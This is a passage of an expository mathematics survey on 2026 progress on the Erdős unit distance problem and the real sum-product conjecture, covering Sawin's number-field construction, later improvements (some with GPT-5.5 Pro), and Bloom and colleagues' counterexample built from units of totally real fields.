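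The lattice itself can be much coarser. For example, 5 factors in the Gaussian integers as (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which already has absolute value 1. The digested proof's method divides this number by its conjugate to get (−7 + 24i)/25, then uses the lattice of Gaussian integers divided by 25, which is 625 times as dense as the Gaussian integers. Sawin keeps (3 + 4i)/5 and needs only the Gaussian-integer multiples of 1/(2 − i), which are 5 times as dense as the Gaussian integers. In a larger field, the lattice is an ideal (with denominators allowed) that need not consist of the multiples of a single number. Sawin's version of the lattice argument works for any such ideal.

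The extra division was needed because, in a general field, the quotient of two ideals of the same type comes from a number x for which x·x̄ is a unit of F, but not necessarily 1. Sawin instead multiplies x by a unit η of F, which multiplies x·x̄ by η². The units of F fall into at most 2^f classes up to squares, so by the pigeonhole principle, at least 1/2^f of the numbers x can be adjusted in this way to share the same value of x·x̄. Rescaling each coordinate then gives them all length 1. For a prime p that splits completely, the number of points falls from about p^(4k) to about p^k per unit of f. The number of directions stays the same, so the excess in the exponent becomes nearly four times as large.

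Sawin also loses fewer ideals to the class number. In his construction, multiplying any of the ideals by its conjugate gives the same ideal of F, so only h(K)/h(F) types can occur, where h is the class number. He bounds this quotient, called the **relative class number**, with an explicit theorem of Stéphane Louboutin, which is much stronger than the bound in the digested proof. For the fields he chose, the older bound would allow a loss of 2.6 × 10^16 per unit of f, while Sawin's allows about 5.2 × 10^4.

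### Primes that split only halfway

The digested proof's tower starts from the rationals, and its root discriminants can be as large as twice the product of the ramified primes. Sawin starts from the quadratic field L = Q(√P), where P is the product of the primes in T, and uses only unramified extensions of L, which have the same root discriminant as L, 2√P. For his T, that is about 1.6 × 10^8, compared with 1.3 × 10^16 for 2P.

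Adjoining √q to L, for a prime q in T, is a step of this kind. It has the same effect as adjoining √(P/q). No odd prime divides both q and P/q, so no odd prime ramifies in this step. To keep 2 from ramifying too, T must contain an odd number of primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. These square roots give the tower |T| − 1 generators.

The choice of small primes matters even more. A prime has about one chance in 2^|T| of splitting completely in the field obtained by adjoining the square roots of all the primes in T. With 13 primes in T, only about one prime in 8,192 splits completely, so a proof that requires complete splitting has to use large primes, which require many points. Sawin lets primes split less. When p does not ramify, the order of its Frobenius element is its **inertia degree** g, and p factors into ideals of norm p^g. He requires only the square of the Frobenius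 element to be trivial, which allows an inertia degree of 2.

This condition is also easier to fit into the tower. In a field made by adjoining square roots, every symmetry squares to the identity, so the condition excludes no prime at the start and removes no generator. The drawback is that an inertia degree of 2 halves the number of prime ideals above p and so reduces the number of choices to its square root. But the primes 2, 3 and 5 become available, and they add far fewer points than a prime like 101.

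Sawin obtains K by adjoining i to F, and each prime ideal of F above p must still split into a conjugate pair in K. This happens when p leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. Otherwise it is enough that p stays prime in Q(√q) for some q in T. For odd p, the remainders modulo a prime ideal of F above p then form a field that contains a field of p² elements, where −1 has a square root.

### The criterion and its parameters

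Each prime ideal of L above a prime in S, the set of small primes, adds one relation. A prime that splits in L therefore costs two relations, and any other prime costs one. The tower is infinite if

|T| + |S| + (number of primes in S that split in L) + 1 ≤ (|T| − 1)²/4.

When this and the splitting conditions hold, the exponent is 1 + δ with δ = N/D, where

N = log(1 − 1/R) + ½ log(2π/e) + Σ log(k(p) + 1)/(4e(p)) − ⅛ log(4P) − ½ log log √(4P),

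D = log(2R · Π p^(k(p)/(2e(p))) + 1).

The sum and the product run over the primes p in S. The value e(p) is 2 for p = 2 and for the primes in T, which ramify in L, and 1 for all other primes. The e in 2π/e is Euler's number.

| Parameter | Role | Sawin's choice |
|---|---|---|
| T | primes that ramify | the 13 odd primes from 3 to 43 |
| S | primes that supply the choices of ideals | the ten primes up to 29, and 47, 71, 79, 97, 101, 107, 109, 139, 151, 163, 167, 179 |
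| k(p) | largest exponent of an ideal above p | 50 for p = 2, 31 for p = 3, falling to 6 for the largest primes |
| R | radius of the window | 72 |

Ten of the primes in S ramify in L, the other twelve stay prime, and none splits. The left side of the tower condition is therefore 13 + 22 + 0 + 1 = 36, which equals the maximum allowed, 12²/4.

The choices of ideals contribute about 9.67 to N. The class number and the sorting of units reduce this by 5.78, and the edge of the window reduces it by another 0.01, so N is 3.88. D is 275.06, so N/D is 0.0141.

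Sawin's rule was that a multiplicity k(p) is worth raising by 1 as long as N increases by at least δ times as much as D. Solving for k(p) gives the integer part of 1/(p^(2δ) − 1), and the same reasoning gives R = 1 + 1/δ. After trying a few values, he used δ = 1/71, which gives a radius of R = 72. He did not optimise any of the choices very carefully.

### When the new sets overtake the grid

The smallest field that fits these parameters comes from adjoining the square roots of all 13 primes in T to the rationals. It has degree 2^13 = 8,192, and by Sawin's bound the corresponding set has at most about 10^1,957,000 points. At that size the grid still has the better exponent. It exceeds 1 by about 0.69/log log n, which is 0.045, three times the 0.0141 that Sawin's theorem guarantees. The grid's excess falls to 0.0141 only when log log n reaches about 49, when n is near 10^(10^21). For it to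 fall to the excess in the digested proof, log log n would have to pass 10^37.

A picture of a few hundred points therefore can't show the effect. MathWorld's *Erdős Unit Distance Problem* illustrates the construction with a set of 625 points, built from a field of degree 4, that has 2,800 unit distances, but adds that in larger sets of the same shape the number of unit distances grows only linearly with the number of points.

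Sawin's theorem covers arbitrarily large n, but not every large n. To estimate how common the covered values are, he shows that the tower contains fields whose degree is any sufficiently large power of 2. For every large N, one of these fields gives a set U of at most N points with an average of at least N^(δ/2) neighbours, up to a constant factor. U could have far fewer than N points, but the 1984 upper bound of Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter limits how few. It implies that m points have on average at most about m^(1/3) neighbours, so U has at least about N^(3δ/2) points. The theorem therefore covers some n between N^0.021 and N, apart from constants. Taking random subsets of U shows that it covers at least about N^0.021 of the values below N.

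Placing separate copies of U side by side until they use up N points gives a set for every large N, but with exponent only 1 + δ/2, or about 1.007. Later work covered every large N without this loss. In a MathOverflow answer on 25 May, Tseng gave a lower bound of n^1.03158935, divided by a constant, for all sufficiently large n. For every n, Lee, Pohoata and Zhu (2026), in *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances*, constructed a set of n points with a stronger property. Every subset A of at least two points contains some distance at least c|A|²/n^(1−δ) times, for fixed positive c and δ. Taking A to be the whole set gives c·n^(1+δ) repetitions, and any large subset still has a distance that repeats many times.

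### The limit of the method

Sawin also asked how large an exponent this argument could give with the best possible fields and parameters, if the lattice and pigeonhole steps stay as they are. He assumed that the relative class number is 1, the smallest possible value, and that every useful prime splits completely, though no field is known to have these advantages. Under these assumptions, the best multiplicities are 5 for the prime 2, 3 for 3, 2 for 5, and 1 for each of 7, 11, 13 and 17. Larger primes add too many points for the number of choices they provide. The exponent still cannot exceed 1 + 1/4.116, or about 1.243, well short of 4/3.

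The real limit is probably lower, since fields with many small split primes may necessarily have large class numbers. Proving this would require lower bounds on the relative class number, which are harder to obtain than upper bounds because Siegel zeros might exist. These are exceptional zeros of the functions that encode how primes split, and they would make some class numbers unusually small. Sawin suggests that the problem may be easier for fields with many small split primes, the only fields that matter here.

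### From 1.014 to 1.036

Others improved the parameters within a day. The blogger nor (2026), in *Improving the lower bound for the unit distance problem*, reported on 21 May that OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Pro had raised the exponent to 1.03172 while leaving Sawin's proof essentially unchanged. The new T is the first 81 odd primes, up to 421, and S has 1,264 primes, up to 16,063. Of the primes in S, 254 split in L and require two relations each. The total is 81 + 1,264 + 254 + 1 = 1,600, which again equals the maximum allowed, 80²/4.

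A larger T helps because the allowance grows like |T|², while the main loss in N, ⅛ log(4P), grows only slightly faster than |T|. N rises from 3.88 to 168.7, and D rises less steeply, from 275 to 5,320. A second choice by GPT 5.5 Pro uses only 74 ramified primes, the first 74 odd primes with 379 replaced by 631. The replacement lets more of the small primes stay prime in L, so that they each add one relation instead of two. This gives 1.03185.

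Emmerich (2026), an optimisation researcher at the University of Jyväskylä, separated the effect of T from that of the other parameters in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates*. Emmerich first kept Sawin's 13 primes for T and searched over S, the multiplicities and R. A greedy method, which repeatedly adds the prime with the best return per relation, reached an exponent of 1.01517. An evolutionary search, which randomly alters a population of candidates, repairs those that break the number-theoretic conditions and keeps the best, reached 1.01526 after about 23,000 evaluations. Sawin's rough choices were thus already close to the best either search found for his T. With 67 ramified primes, the same framework gave 1.031.

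Most of the later progress came from changes to the proof. The table shows how the record changed up to 25 May. It gives the MathOverflow results as they appear in *Erdős unit distance exponent*, a public list of the known bounds.

| Date in 2026 | Contributor | Exponent | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Sawin | 1.01411 | first explicit construction with a sizeable gain |
| 21 May | nor, with GPT 5.5 Pro | 1.03172 | 81 ramified primes |
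| 21 May | mlewko, with GPT 5.5 Pro | 1.03184 | 74 ramified primes |
| 22 May | spiderduckpig | 1.03190 | five ramified primes exchanged |
| 22 May | spiderduckpig | 1.03335 | finer Golod-Shafarevich count |
| 22 May | Naslund | 1.03447 | better class number and geometric estimates |
| about 24 May | Naslund | 1.03467 | fuller use of the class group estimate |
| about 25 May | Naslund | 1.03583 | lattice cell volume used to count points |

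By 22 May, exchanging individual primes had almost stopped helping. The MathOverflow user spiderduckpig then refined the Golod-Shafarevich step. Sawin's version counts every relation equally, although a relation that first takes effect on long words restricts the group less than one that acts on short words. A weighted count can include this difference, which allows more small primes.

Naslund, working with GPT 5.5 Pro, combined this with a better estimate of the class number and other improvements. The last change in the table addresses a weakness that Sawin himself had pointed out. Sawin bounds the number of points by how many discs fit in the window without overlapping, which is much larger than the average number of points. Naslund uses the volume of the lattice's repeating cell instead. The best T then has only 39 primes. These changes alter steps that Sawin held fixed when he derived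 the limit of 1.243, so his proof does not directly cover them.

On 4 July, Terence Tao wrote on What's new that the best known exponent was 1.03583. Emmerich mentions June posts in the MathOverflow discussion that report a value just over 1.036, but Naslund's 1.03583 is the highest with a recorded author and method.

The upper bound has not changed. MathWorld, whose entry cites a page dated 1 October 2026, still lists n^(4/3) as the best independently established one. Tao explains why this bound is so hard to improve by considering a parabola in place of the circle. Call two points neighbours if one can reach the other by moving t to the right and t² up, for some number t. In a rectangular grid about n^(1/3) wide and n^(2/3) high, a typical point has about n^(1/3) neighbours, one for each whole number t that fits. This gives about n^(4/3) neighbouring pairs in total, so the exponent 4/3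 is correct for the parabola. Proving a better bound for unit distances must therefore use a property of the circle that the parabola lacks.

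## How was the sum-product conjecture refuted for real numbers?

Bloom and colleagues proved that there are a fixed c > 0 and arbitrarily large finite sets A of real numbers with

max(|A + A|, |AA|) ≤ |A|^(2−c).

These sets consist of algebraic integers from totally real number fields, and one embedding of each field maps them to real numbers. The degree of the field grows with the size of A, so the theorem does not settle the conjecture for whole numbers, where it remains open.

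The earlier lower bounds also remain valid. In a talk at Stanford on 28 May, *The sum-product conjecture over the reals is false*, Schildkraut (2026) mentioned that such partial results are used in harmonic analysis, the study of expander graphs (sparse but well-connected networks) and estimates of exponential sums.

### Repeating a small gain in many dimensions

Bloom begins his 31 May post with an easier question, which is how far the number of sums can exceed the number of differences. Writing A − A for the set of all differences a − b, the bound |A + A| ≤ |A − A|^(1+o(1)) does not hold in general. The set {0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12, 14} has 26 distinct sums and 25 distinct differences. Lists of d numbers from this set, added or subtracted coordinate by coordinate, have 26^d sums and 25^d differences, because the coordinates are independent. The exponent log 26/log 25, about 1.012, is the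 same for every d, so the bound fails for arbitrarily large sets. Combinatorialists call this the tensor power trick.

The same trick disproves the sum-product conjecture for lists of numbers. There are 2^d lists of length d whose coordinates are all 1 or 2. They have 3^d sums, because each coordinate of a sum is 2, 3 or 4, and 3^d products, because each coordinate of a product is 1, 2 or 4. Both counts equal the number of lists raised to the power log 3/log 2, about 1.585. But the conjecture concerns real numbers, and a list can't be replaced by a single coordinate, because keeping only the first coordinate of each list leaves just the numbers 1 and 2.

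The d embeddings of a totally real field of degree d turn each integer of the field into a list of d real numbers. Adding or multiplying two integers adds or multiplies their lists coordinate by coordinate, and different integers differ in every coordinate. A set of these lists can therefore be replaced by the set of their first coordinates without changing its size, its number of sums or its number of products. But the coordinates are no longer independent, since any one of them determines all the others. The gain in each dimension therefore has to come from the lattice of integers as a whole, and Bloom and colleagues found it by adapting an older one-dimensional example.

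### The Balog-Wooley example

In 2017, Balog and Wooley built an example by multiplying an interval by a short geometric progression. Let P be the whole numbers from N to 2N − 1, and let G be the first k powers of 2, from 1 to 2^(k−1). The set A = GP consists of all products of a number in G and a number in P. Any two numbers in P differ by less than a factor of 2, so different pairs give different products, and A has kN elements.

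The geometric progression keeps the number of products down. Any product of two elements of A is a product of two powers of 2, for which there are only 2k − 1 possibilities, times a product of two numbers from P, for which there are at most N². This gives

|AA| ≤ (2k − 1)N² < (2/k)|A|².

The interval limits the number of sums. Every element of A is less than 2^k · N, so there are at most 2^(k+1) · N sums. This is far below |A|² = k²N² as long as 2^k is not much larger than N.

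With N = 1,024 and k = 10, the set has 10,240 elements and |A|² is about 105 million. There are at most 2.1 million sums and, counting each pair from P once, at most 10 million products, or 9.5% of |A|². Squaring N and doubling k lowers this bound to 4.9%. But k cannot be much larger than log₂ N, because each further power of 2 doubles the range of the sums. The saving is therefore only a factor of about log |A|, which grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of |A|.

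Balog and Wooley used the example to refute a variant of the conjecture that concerns additive energy, the number of solutions to a + b = a′ + b′ within a set. The example does not refute the original conjecture because powers of 2 are too sparse, with only about 1.44Y of them between 1 and e^Y. A power saving requires a set of multipliers that has few products but whose size is a fixed power of the number of integers in its range.

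### Units in place of powers of 2

The units of a number field of large degree are dense enough. Let K be a totally real field of degree d, X a large whole number, Y a constant and ε a small constant. Bloom and colleagues define

- P as the set of integers of K whose d embeddings all lie between (1 − ε)X and (1 + ε)X,
- G as the set of units of K whose d embeddings all have absolute value between e^(−Y) and e^Y,

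and again take A = GP. The set P is a box in the lattice of integers and replaces the interval. Taking logarithms turns G into a box in the lattice of units, which replaces the geometric progression. This second lattice has dimension d − 1. The embeddings of a unit multiply to 1 or −1, so the logarithms of their absolute values add up to 0, and the last one is determined by the rest.

In Q(√2), every unit is a power of 1 + √2 or the negative of such a power. The logarithm of 1 + √2 is about 0.88, so with Y = 2 the exponent can run from −2 to 2. The ten resulting units are ±1 and approximately ±0.17, ±0.41, ±2.41 and ±5.83. Multiplying two of them adds their exponents, so the products have exponents from −4 to 4. This gives only 18 distinct products, while ten numbers can have as many as 55.

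When X = 10 and ε = 0.236, the box P contains seven integers of the field: 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 10 + √2 and 10 − √2. Multiplying them by the ten units gives a set A of 70 numbers. The seven elements of P have 28 distinct products, the most possible, and multiplying these by the 18 products of the units gives 504 distinct products for A. The 70 numbers form 2,485 pairs, so A has only about a fifth of the distinct products it could have.

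In Q(√2), the number of units in G grows only in proportion to Y, just as with powers of 2. The advantage comes from fields of higher degree d. If the regulator is at most C^d for some constant C, then G contains at least about (Y/C)^(d−1) units. These units lie in a box with radius e^Y in every coordinate, which contains at most (2e^Y + 1)^d integers. For a fixed Y larger than C, both numbers are exponential in d, so the number of units is a power of the number of integers, with an exponent of roughly log(Y/C)/Y that is small but does not shrink as d grows.

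### Why the products up are distinct

A saving relative to |A|² is useful only if A is large, so different pairs (u, p) should give different elements of A. Suppose u₁p₁ = u₂p₂. Then the unit u₁/u₂ equals p₂/p₁. Since all embeddings of p₁ and p₂ are close to X, all embeddings of this unit are close to 1. The proof needs a definition of "close" that forces the unit to be 1, whatever the degree of the field.

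The golden ratio φ = (1 + √5)/2, about 1.618, provides one. If every embedding of a unit u has absolute value strictly between 1/φ and φ, then u is 1 or −1. To prove this, let

α = u² + 1/u² − 2 = (u − 1/u)²,

which is an integer of the field. If u is neither 1 nor −1, every embedding of α is the square of a nonzero real number, so it is positive. It is also less than 1, because x² + 1/x² equals 3 at x = φ and at x = 1/φ and is smaller in between. The product of all the embeddings of α then lies strictly between 0 and 1. But for any integer of the field this product is a whole number, which is a contradiction. The interval in the lemma is as wide as possible, since φ is itself a unit of Q(√5) and its two embeddings have absolute values φ and 1/φ.

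The embeddings of p₂/p₁ lie between (1 − ε)/(1 + ε) and (1 + ε)/(1 − ε), and any ε below √5 − 2, about 0.236, keeps them inside the interval. The unit p₂/p₁ must then be 1 or −1, and it cannot be −1 because all embeddings of p₁ and p₂ are positive. So p₁ = p₂, which means each element of A arises in only one way and |A| = |G| · |P|. The argument depends on placing the box P around X. In Q(√2), for example, a large box around 0 contains 1 and 1 + √2, whose ratio is a unit, so the same element of A could arise in several ways.

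### Counting the sums and the products

Multiplying an element of P by a unit from G increases each embedding by a factor of at most e^Y. All elements of A therefore lie in a box of radius (1 + ε)Xe^Y around 0, and all sums lie in a box twice as large. As in the unit distance proof, two different integers of the field differ by at least 1 in some coordinate, so a box of radius R can contain at most (2R + 1)^d integers. The averaging argument from the same proof bounds P from below, by (εX)^d divided by the square root of the discriminant. If the discriminant is at most C^d, comparing the two estimates gives

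|A + A| ≤ (C₁e^Y)^d · |A|

for another constant C₁. The parameter X has cancelled.

For the products, AA is the set of all products of an element of GG and an element of PP. The proof makes no attempt to save anything in PP and uses |PP| ≤ |P|². Since |A|² = |G|²|P|², the ratio of |AA| to |A|² is at most |GG|/|G|². In the example with Q(√2) this ratio is 18/100. In general GG lies in the same kind of box as G, with 2Y in place of Y, so it is larger than G by at most a constant factor per dimension. This gives, for some constant C₂,

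|AA| ≤ C₂^d · |A|²/Y^(d−1).

A larger Y makes the products fewer by a factor of Y per dimension but allows the number of sums to grow by a factor of e^Y per dimension. In one dimension that trade was fatal. Here Y can stay fixed, and X then pays for the extra sums. Bloom and colleagues first choose Y large enough that |AA| is at most 2^(−d) · |A|². Increasing X afterwards makes A larger, while |A + A|/|A| stays below a fixed number to the power d. For every X ≥ 1, they obtain a set A with between X^d and (CX)^d elements and

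|A + A| ≤ C^d · |A| and |AA| ≤ 2^(−d) · |A|²,

where C is now a single constant large enough for all these bounds.

A very large X makes the sum set almost as small as possible. For any δ between 0 and 1, choosing X = C^(1/δ) gives |A + A| ≤ |A|^(1+δ) and |AA| ≤ |A|^(2−cδ), where c does not depend on δ. Solymosi's 2009 inequality, |A + A|² · |AA| ≥ |A|^(4−o(1)), implies that a set with at most |A|^(1+δ) sums must have at least |A|^(2−2δ−o(1)) products. For sets with few sums, the construction's bound on products therefore has the best possible form, and only the constant c can be improved.

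### Why the degree has to grow

With X and Y fixed, each additional dimension multiplies the size of A by roughly the same number M and gains a factor of at least 2 in the products. If |A| is M^d, the total gain is at least 2^d = |A|^(log 2/log M), a fixed power of |A|. Making A larger without changing M requires raising the degree d, so the counterexamples need fields whose degree grows like log |A|.

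In a fixed field, A can grow only if X or Y grows. If Y stays fixed, the bound on |AA| is smaller than |A|² by at most a constant factor. For Q(√2) and Y = 2, it stays at |AA| ≤ 0.18|A|² however large X becomes. Letting Y grow improves the bound, but e^Y can't be much larger than X without making the bound on the sums useless. The bound on |AA| is then smaller than |A|² by a factor of at most about (log X)^(d−1), which for fixed d is a power of log |A|, as in the Balog-Wooley example.

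This calculation shows only that the estimates stop working, and the true number of sums might have been smaller. Lemley and Chew (2026) ruled that out in October, proving in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* that in any fixed totally real field, the sets A = GP satisfy the conjecture however X and Y grow relative to each other. Their theorem also covers irregular subsets of the additive box that are not too sparse, and any subset of G that contains a fixed proportion of it.

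Part of their proof shows that P has nearly |P|² products on its own, so a power saving in AA has to come from G. In a fixed degree, G has only about Y^(d−1) elements, so Y must be at least a fixed power of |A|. The units in G therefore vary in size far more than the elements of P do, and in most pairs from A one number is much larger than the other. Lemley and Chew show that different pairs of this kind have different sums. Almost every pair therefore has its own sum, and the number of sums is |A|²/2, up to a relative error of about (log Y)^C/Y for some constant C.

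The theorem concerns one field at a time. It does not cover a sequence of different fields that all have the same degree.

### The discriminant and the regulator

These estimates need totally real fields of unbounded degree d whose discriminant and regulator are both at most C^d for a fixed C. Martinet had already used class field towers to construct suitable fields. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna later found a tower in which the root discriminants stay below 857.57, compared with a bound of 510,510 in the digested version of the unit distance proof.

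The bound on the regulator then follows from a classical estimate. For a totally real field of degree d, the class number times the regulator is at most 4(π/12)^d times the discriminant. The class number is at least 1, and 4(π/12)^d is less than 1 when d is at least 2, so the regulator is no larger than the discriminant. Number theorists had previously used regulator bounds of this kind to construct explicit lattice packings of spheres.

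The class number causes no loss in the sum-product construction, although it was one of the main sources of loss in the unit distance proof. The construction uses only units and integers of the field, so it doesn't require finding a generator for an ideal. A larger class number even lowers the upper bound on the regulator, because the estimate bounds the product of the two.

### How the authors found the proof

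The OpenAI counterexample led Bloom and colleagues back to number fields of large degree. Their first version of the argument was closer to the unit distance proof than their final one. It used fields in which small primes split completely, and its multipliers were elements whose only prime factors were ideals above those primes. To their surprise, they found that they could use units as the multipliers instead, and so did not need the split primes.

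Most of the number theory in the final proof is standard textbook material, and the main result taken from the research literature is that the fields exist. According to the blog Computational Complexity, the proof is readable and the ideas it needed already existed, although algebraic number theory is not a standard tool for this problem.

AI played a smaller part in this proof than in the unit distance proof. Bloom and colleagues report that they used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board early on, but that they came up with the main ideas and almost all of the final proof, and wrote the whole paper themselves. The exception is the golden-ratio lemma, which GPT-5.5 Pro suggested. They had previously used a more complicated theorem of Schinzel, which also keeps units a fixed distance from 1 in every field. The lemma made the proof shorter and more elementary, but the result did not depend on it.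 AI systems have since produced their own proofs, which Huang (2026) compares with the human one in *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*.

### The size of the saving

Bloom and colleagues sketch a calculation that gives c ≥ 0.00000087, with Y = 1,140,402 and X equal to e^1,140,402 rounded down. They did not try to make c large, and they warn against taking this value too seriously because small changes to the argument would improve it.

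The reason for these enormous parameters is a large constant in the bound on the products. Leaving out a much smaller term, the calculation gives

|AA| ≤ (419,531/Y)^d · |A|²,

so Y must exceed 419,531 before there is any saving. Beyond that point, the logarithm of the saving per dimension is log(Y/419,531). But X has to be about e^Y to keep the sums under control, so each dimension also adds about Y to log |A|. The saving in the exponent is therefore roughly log(Y/419,531)/Y. This is largest when Y is e times 419,531, which is about 1,140,400, and its value there is 1 divided by the same number.

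The constant is so large because the regulator bound, about 225^d, enters the calculation twice. Bloom and colleagues bound |GG| from above by counting how many units can fit in its box, and bound |G| from below using the regulator. The calculation depends on |GG|/|G|², so any loss in the lower bound on |G| is squared.

The next day, with the help of GPT-5.5 Thinking, Althoefer (2026) removed one of the two factors by comparing GG directly with G in *A Checked Improvement of the Numerical Constant in Section 5*. Althoefer takes as many units as possible from the box for 2Y so that no two of them have a quotient in G. In logarithmic coordinates, half-size copies of the box for Y centred on these units do not overlap, and they all fit inside a box five times as wide as each copy, so there are at most 5^(d−1) such units. Every unit in the box for 2Y is one of them times an element of G, so |GG|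 is at most 5^(d−1) · |G|.

Althoefer also lowers the regulator bound. The classical estimate contains a free parameter s, which Bloom and colleagues set to 2. Setting s near 1.372 instead reduces the bound from about 225 to just under 103 per dimension.

| | Bloom and colleagues | Althoefer |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator bound per dimension | about 225 | 103 |
| Products relative to the square of the size of A, per dimension | 419,531/Y | 515/Y |
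| Y | 1,140,402 | 1,415 |
| X (rounded down) | e^1,140,402 | e^1,423 |
| Saving c | 0.00000087 | 0.0007 |

With Althoefer's values, each extra dimension multiplies the size of A by a number with more than 600 digits and gains a factor of about 2.7 in the products. *Sum-product exponent for the reals*, a public list of known bounds, gives the slightly higher optimised value of 0.000719 for the same argument.

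Bloom and colleagues suspected that an optimised version would use the small split primes again. In October, Zhang, Zeng and Wang reached an exponent of 1.95835 by adding small prime ideals to the construction (*Ideal-Smooth Sets and an Explicit Upper Bound for the Real Sum-Product Exponent*, 2026). Their multipliers are elements whose factorisations use only a selected set of prime ideals, each with a limited exponent. The units are the special case in which all the exponents are 0. Allowing nonzero exponents gives many more multipliers, but the class number matters again, because a selected ideal need not consist of the multiples of a single number.

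Zhang and colleagues keep the products distinct by allowing only integers in P that are not divisible by any of the selected prime ideals. Any selected primes in a product's factorisation must then come from the multiplier. This reduces the size of P by at most a factor of 2 for each selected prime ideal.

They also drop the requirement that the field be totally real. Placing A on the real line takes only one real embedding, and allowing complex embeddings lets them use towers with smaller root discriminants. In their tower, at most three fifths of the embeddings are real and the root discriminant stays below 84.4, about a tenth of the value for the tower of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna.

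As in Sawin's proof, the small primes split only partly. Zhang and colleagues require the 32nd power of the Frobenius element to be trivial for all prime ideals of norm below 16,800,001 in a base field of degree 5, and for some of the smallest they require this of the 4th or 8th power. The 32nd-power condition can add as many as 168 million relations, far too many for the plain d²/4 criterion. But a relation that is a 32nd power affects only words of length 32 or more. In the weighted version of the Golod-Shafarevich count, each such relation has weight 0.28^32, or about 2 × 10^-18, so all of them together weigh less than a billionth and the tower is still infinite.

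The resulting saving of 0.04165 is about 48,000 times the one in the original paper, whose authors had expected any variant of the argument to give a very small value. The best possible exponent for real numbers is now known to lie between 1.3356, Cushman's lower bound, and 1.95835.

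## Which other problems did the sum-product construction settle?

Bloom and colleagues used the same two lattices on several related questions, including a stronger conjecture of Erdős about sums and products of more than two numbers. For a whole number k, let kA be the set of all sums of k elements of A, and let A^(k) be the set of all products of k elements. Neither set can have more than |A|^k elements. Erdős conjectured that for every k ≥ 2 and every ε > 0, all large enough sets satisfy

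max(|kA|, |A^(k)|) ≥ |A|^(k − ε).

He stated this for integers, and he and Szemerédi also asked it for real numbers.

### Sums and products of many terms

The counterexample for two terms already refutes the real version for every k. Each further term multiplies the number of sums or products by at most |A|, so a set with at most |A|^(2−c) of each for two terms has at most |A|^(k−c) of each for k terms. That exponent is still close to k. Bloom and colleagues found much smaller ones: for every k ≥ 3 there are arbitrarily large sets of real numbers with

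max(|kA|, |A^(k)|) ≤ |A|^(C log k/log log k),

where C is a constant that they did not calculate. For k = 1,000,000 the fraction log k/log log k is about 5.3.

The construction is simpler than the one for two terms because it drops the additive box P and takes A to be the box of units G. In a field of degree d, G has at least about (Y/C)^(d−1) elements. A product of k elements of G is a unit in the box for kY, which contains at most (CkY)^(d−1) units. A sum of k elements of G is an integer of the field whose embeddings are all at most ke^Y in absolute value, and there are at most (Cke^Y)^d such integers. Apart from constants, each dimension adds log Y to log |A| and at most Y + log k to the logarithm of either count. Setting Y near log k gives the stated exponent. The exponent depends on k only through log k because adding k numbers stretches the box by a factor of k, however many dimensions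 it has.

The same estimate does not help when k = 2, because the ratio Y/log Y is always at least e, about 2.72, and two-term sums cannot have an exponent above 2. The main theorem therefore also needs the additive box.

The exponent must grow with k. Bloom and colleagues note that combining a theorem of Mudgal with a recent structure theorem of Gowers, Green, Manners and Tao for sets with few sums gives max(|kA|, |A^(k)|) ≥ |A|^((log k)^c) for some fixed c > 0 and every finite set A of real numbers. For integers, Pálvölgyi and Zhelezov had already proved a lower bound with exponent of order log k/log log k. Bloom and colleagues think the same is likely true for real numbers, but that a proof would need better bounds for a problem about linear equations.

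### Linear equations in a multiplicative group

The numbers 2 and 3 generate a multiplicative group that consists of all products of their powers, such as 12, 1/2 and 8/9. Its **rank** is 2, the number of independent generators. In this group the equation x + y = 1 has only four solutions, apart from the order of the terms: 1/2 + 1/2, 1/3 + 2/3, 1/4 + 3/4 and 1/9 + 8/9. Number theorists ask how many solutions the equation

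x₁ + x₂ + … + x_k = 1

can have when all the terms come from a group of rank d. They count only non-degenerate solutions, in which no selection of terms adds up to 0. Otherwise a pair such as x and −x could cancel, and there could be infinitely many solutions.

In 2002 Evertse, Schlickewei and Schmidt proved that there are at most exp(C_k · d) solutions, where C_k depends only on k. Amoroso and Viada later improved C_k, and *Systems of equations with elements of finitely generated groups* (2026) quotes their bound, which for terms from a group of rank d is (8k)^(4k⁴(k + kd + 1)). The exponent is linear in d in both bounds. Number theorists had conjectured that it could be lowered to d raised to a power less than 1. The known examples supported this, since Erdős, Stewart and Tijdeman had constructed groups of rational numbers with about exp(c(d/log d)^(1 − 1/k)) solutions.

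The box of units gives many more, by the pigeonhole principle. Let A be the positive elements of G, which are half of it. There are |A|^k ways to choose k elements in order, but their sums take at most (Cke^Y)^d different values. Some number x is therefore the sum in at least |A|^k/(Cke^Y)^d ways. Dividing each such sum by x gives a solution of

a₁/x + a₂/x + … + a_k/x = 1.

The units have rank d − 1, and x adds at most one generator, so all the terms lie in a group of rank at most d. Every term is positive, so no selection of them adds up to 0. Setting Y = k gives at least exp(c · k log k · d) solutions for some c > 0, provided k is larger than some constant.

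The number of solutions can therefore grow exponentially in the rank d, as the upper bound allows. For a fixed k, no bound of the form exp(C·d^(1−c)) can hold for all groups of real numbers. The correct dependence on k is still unknown, since the coefficient of d in the exponent is of order k log k in the construction and k⁵ log k in the bound of Amoroso and Viada. A bound with a smaller power of d remains possible for groups of rational numbers, because the construction needs fields of growing degree.

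These bounds also limit how few sums a set can have. If A lies in a group of rank r, dividing a + b = s by s gives an equation with a limited number of solutions, so no s can be a sum in very many ways. In this way Zhang, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Near-quadratic sum-product estimates in fixed number fields*, derive

|A + A| ≥ (|A|² − |A|)/2^(16(r+1))

from a theorem of Beukers and Schlickewei. The denominator amounts to a fixed power of |A| only if r is at least proportional to log |A|. With Y fixed, the units in G have a rank of this size.

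Solymosi (2026) points out in *One Arithmetic Gadget, Two Problems* that a similar threshold applies to unit distances. For every η > 0 there is a constant c such that n points have fewer than n^(1+η) unit distances whose directions, written as complex numbers, lie in a group of rank below c log n. The directions in Erdős's grid have rank at most about log n/log log n, which is too small to give n^(1+η) unit distances for any fixed η > 0 when n is large. In OpenAI's construction, the rank is proportional to log n.

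### Equations between units

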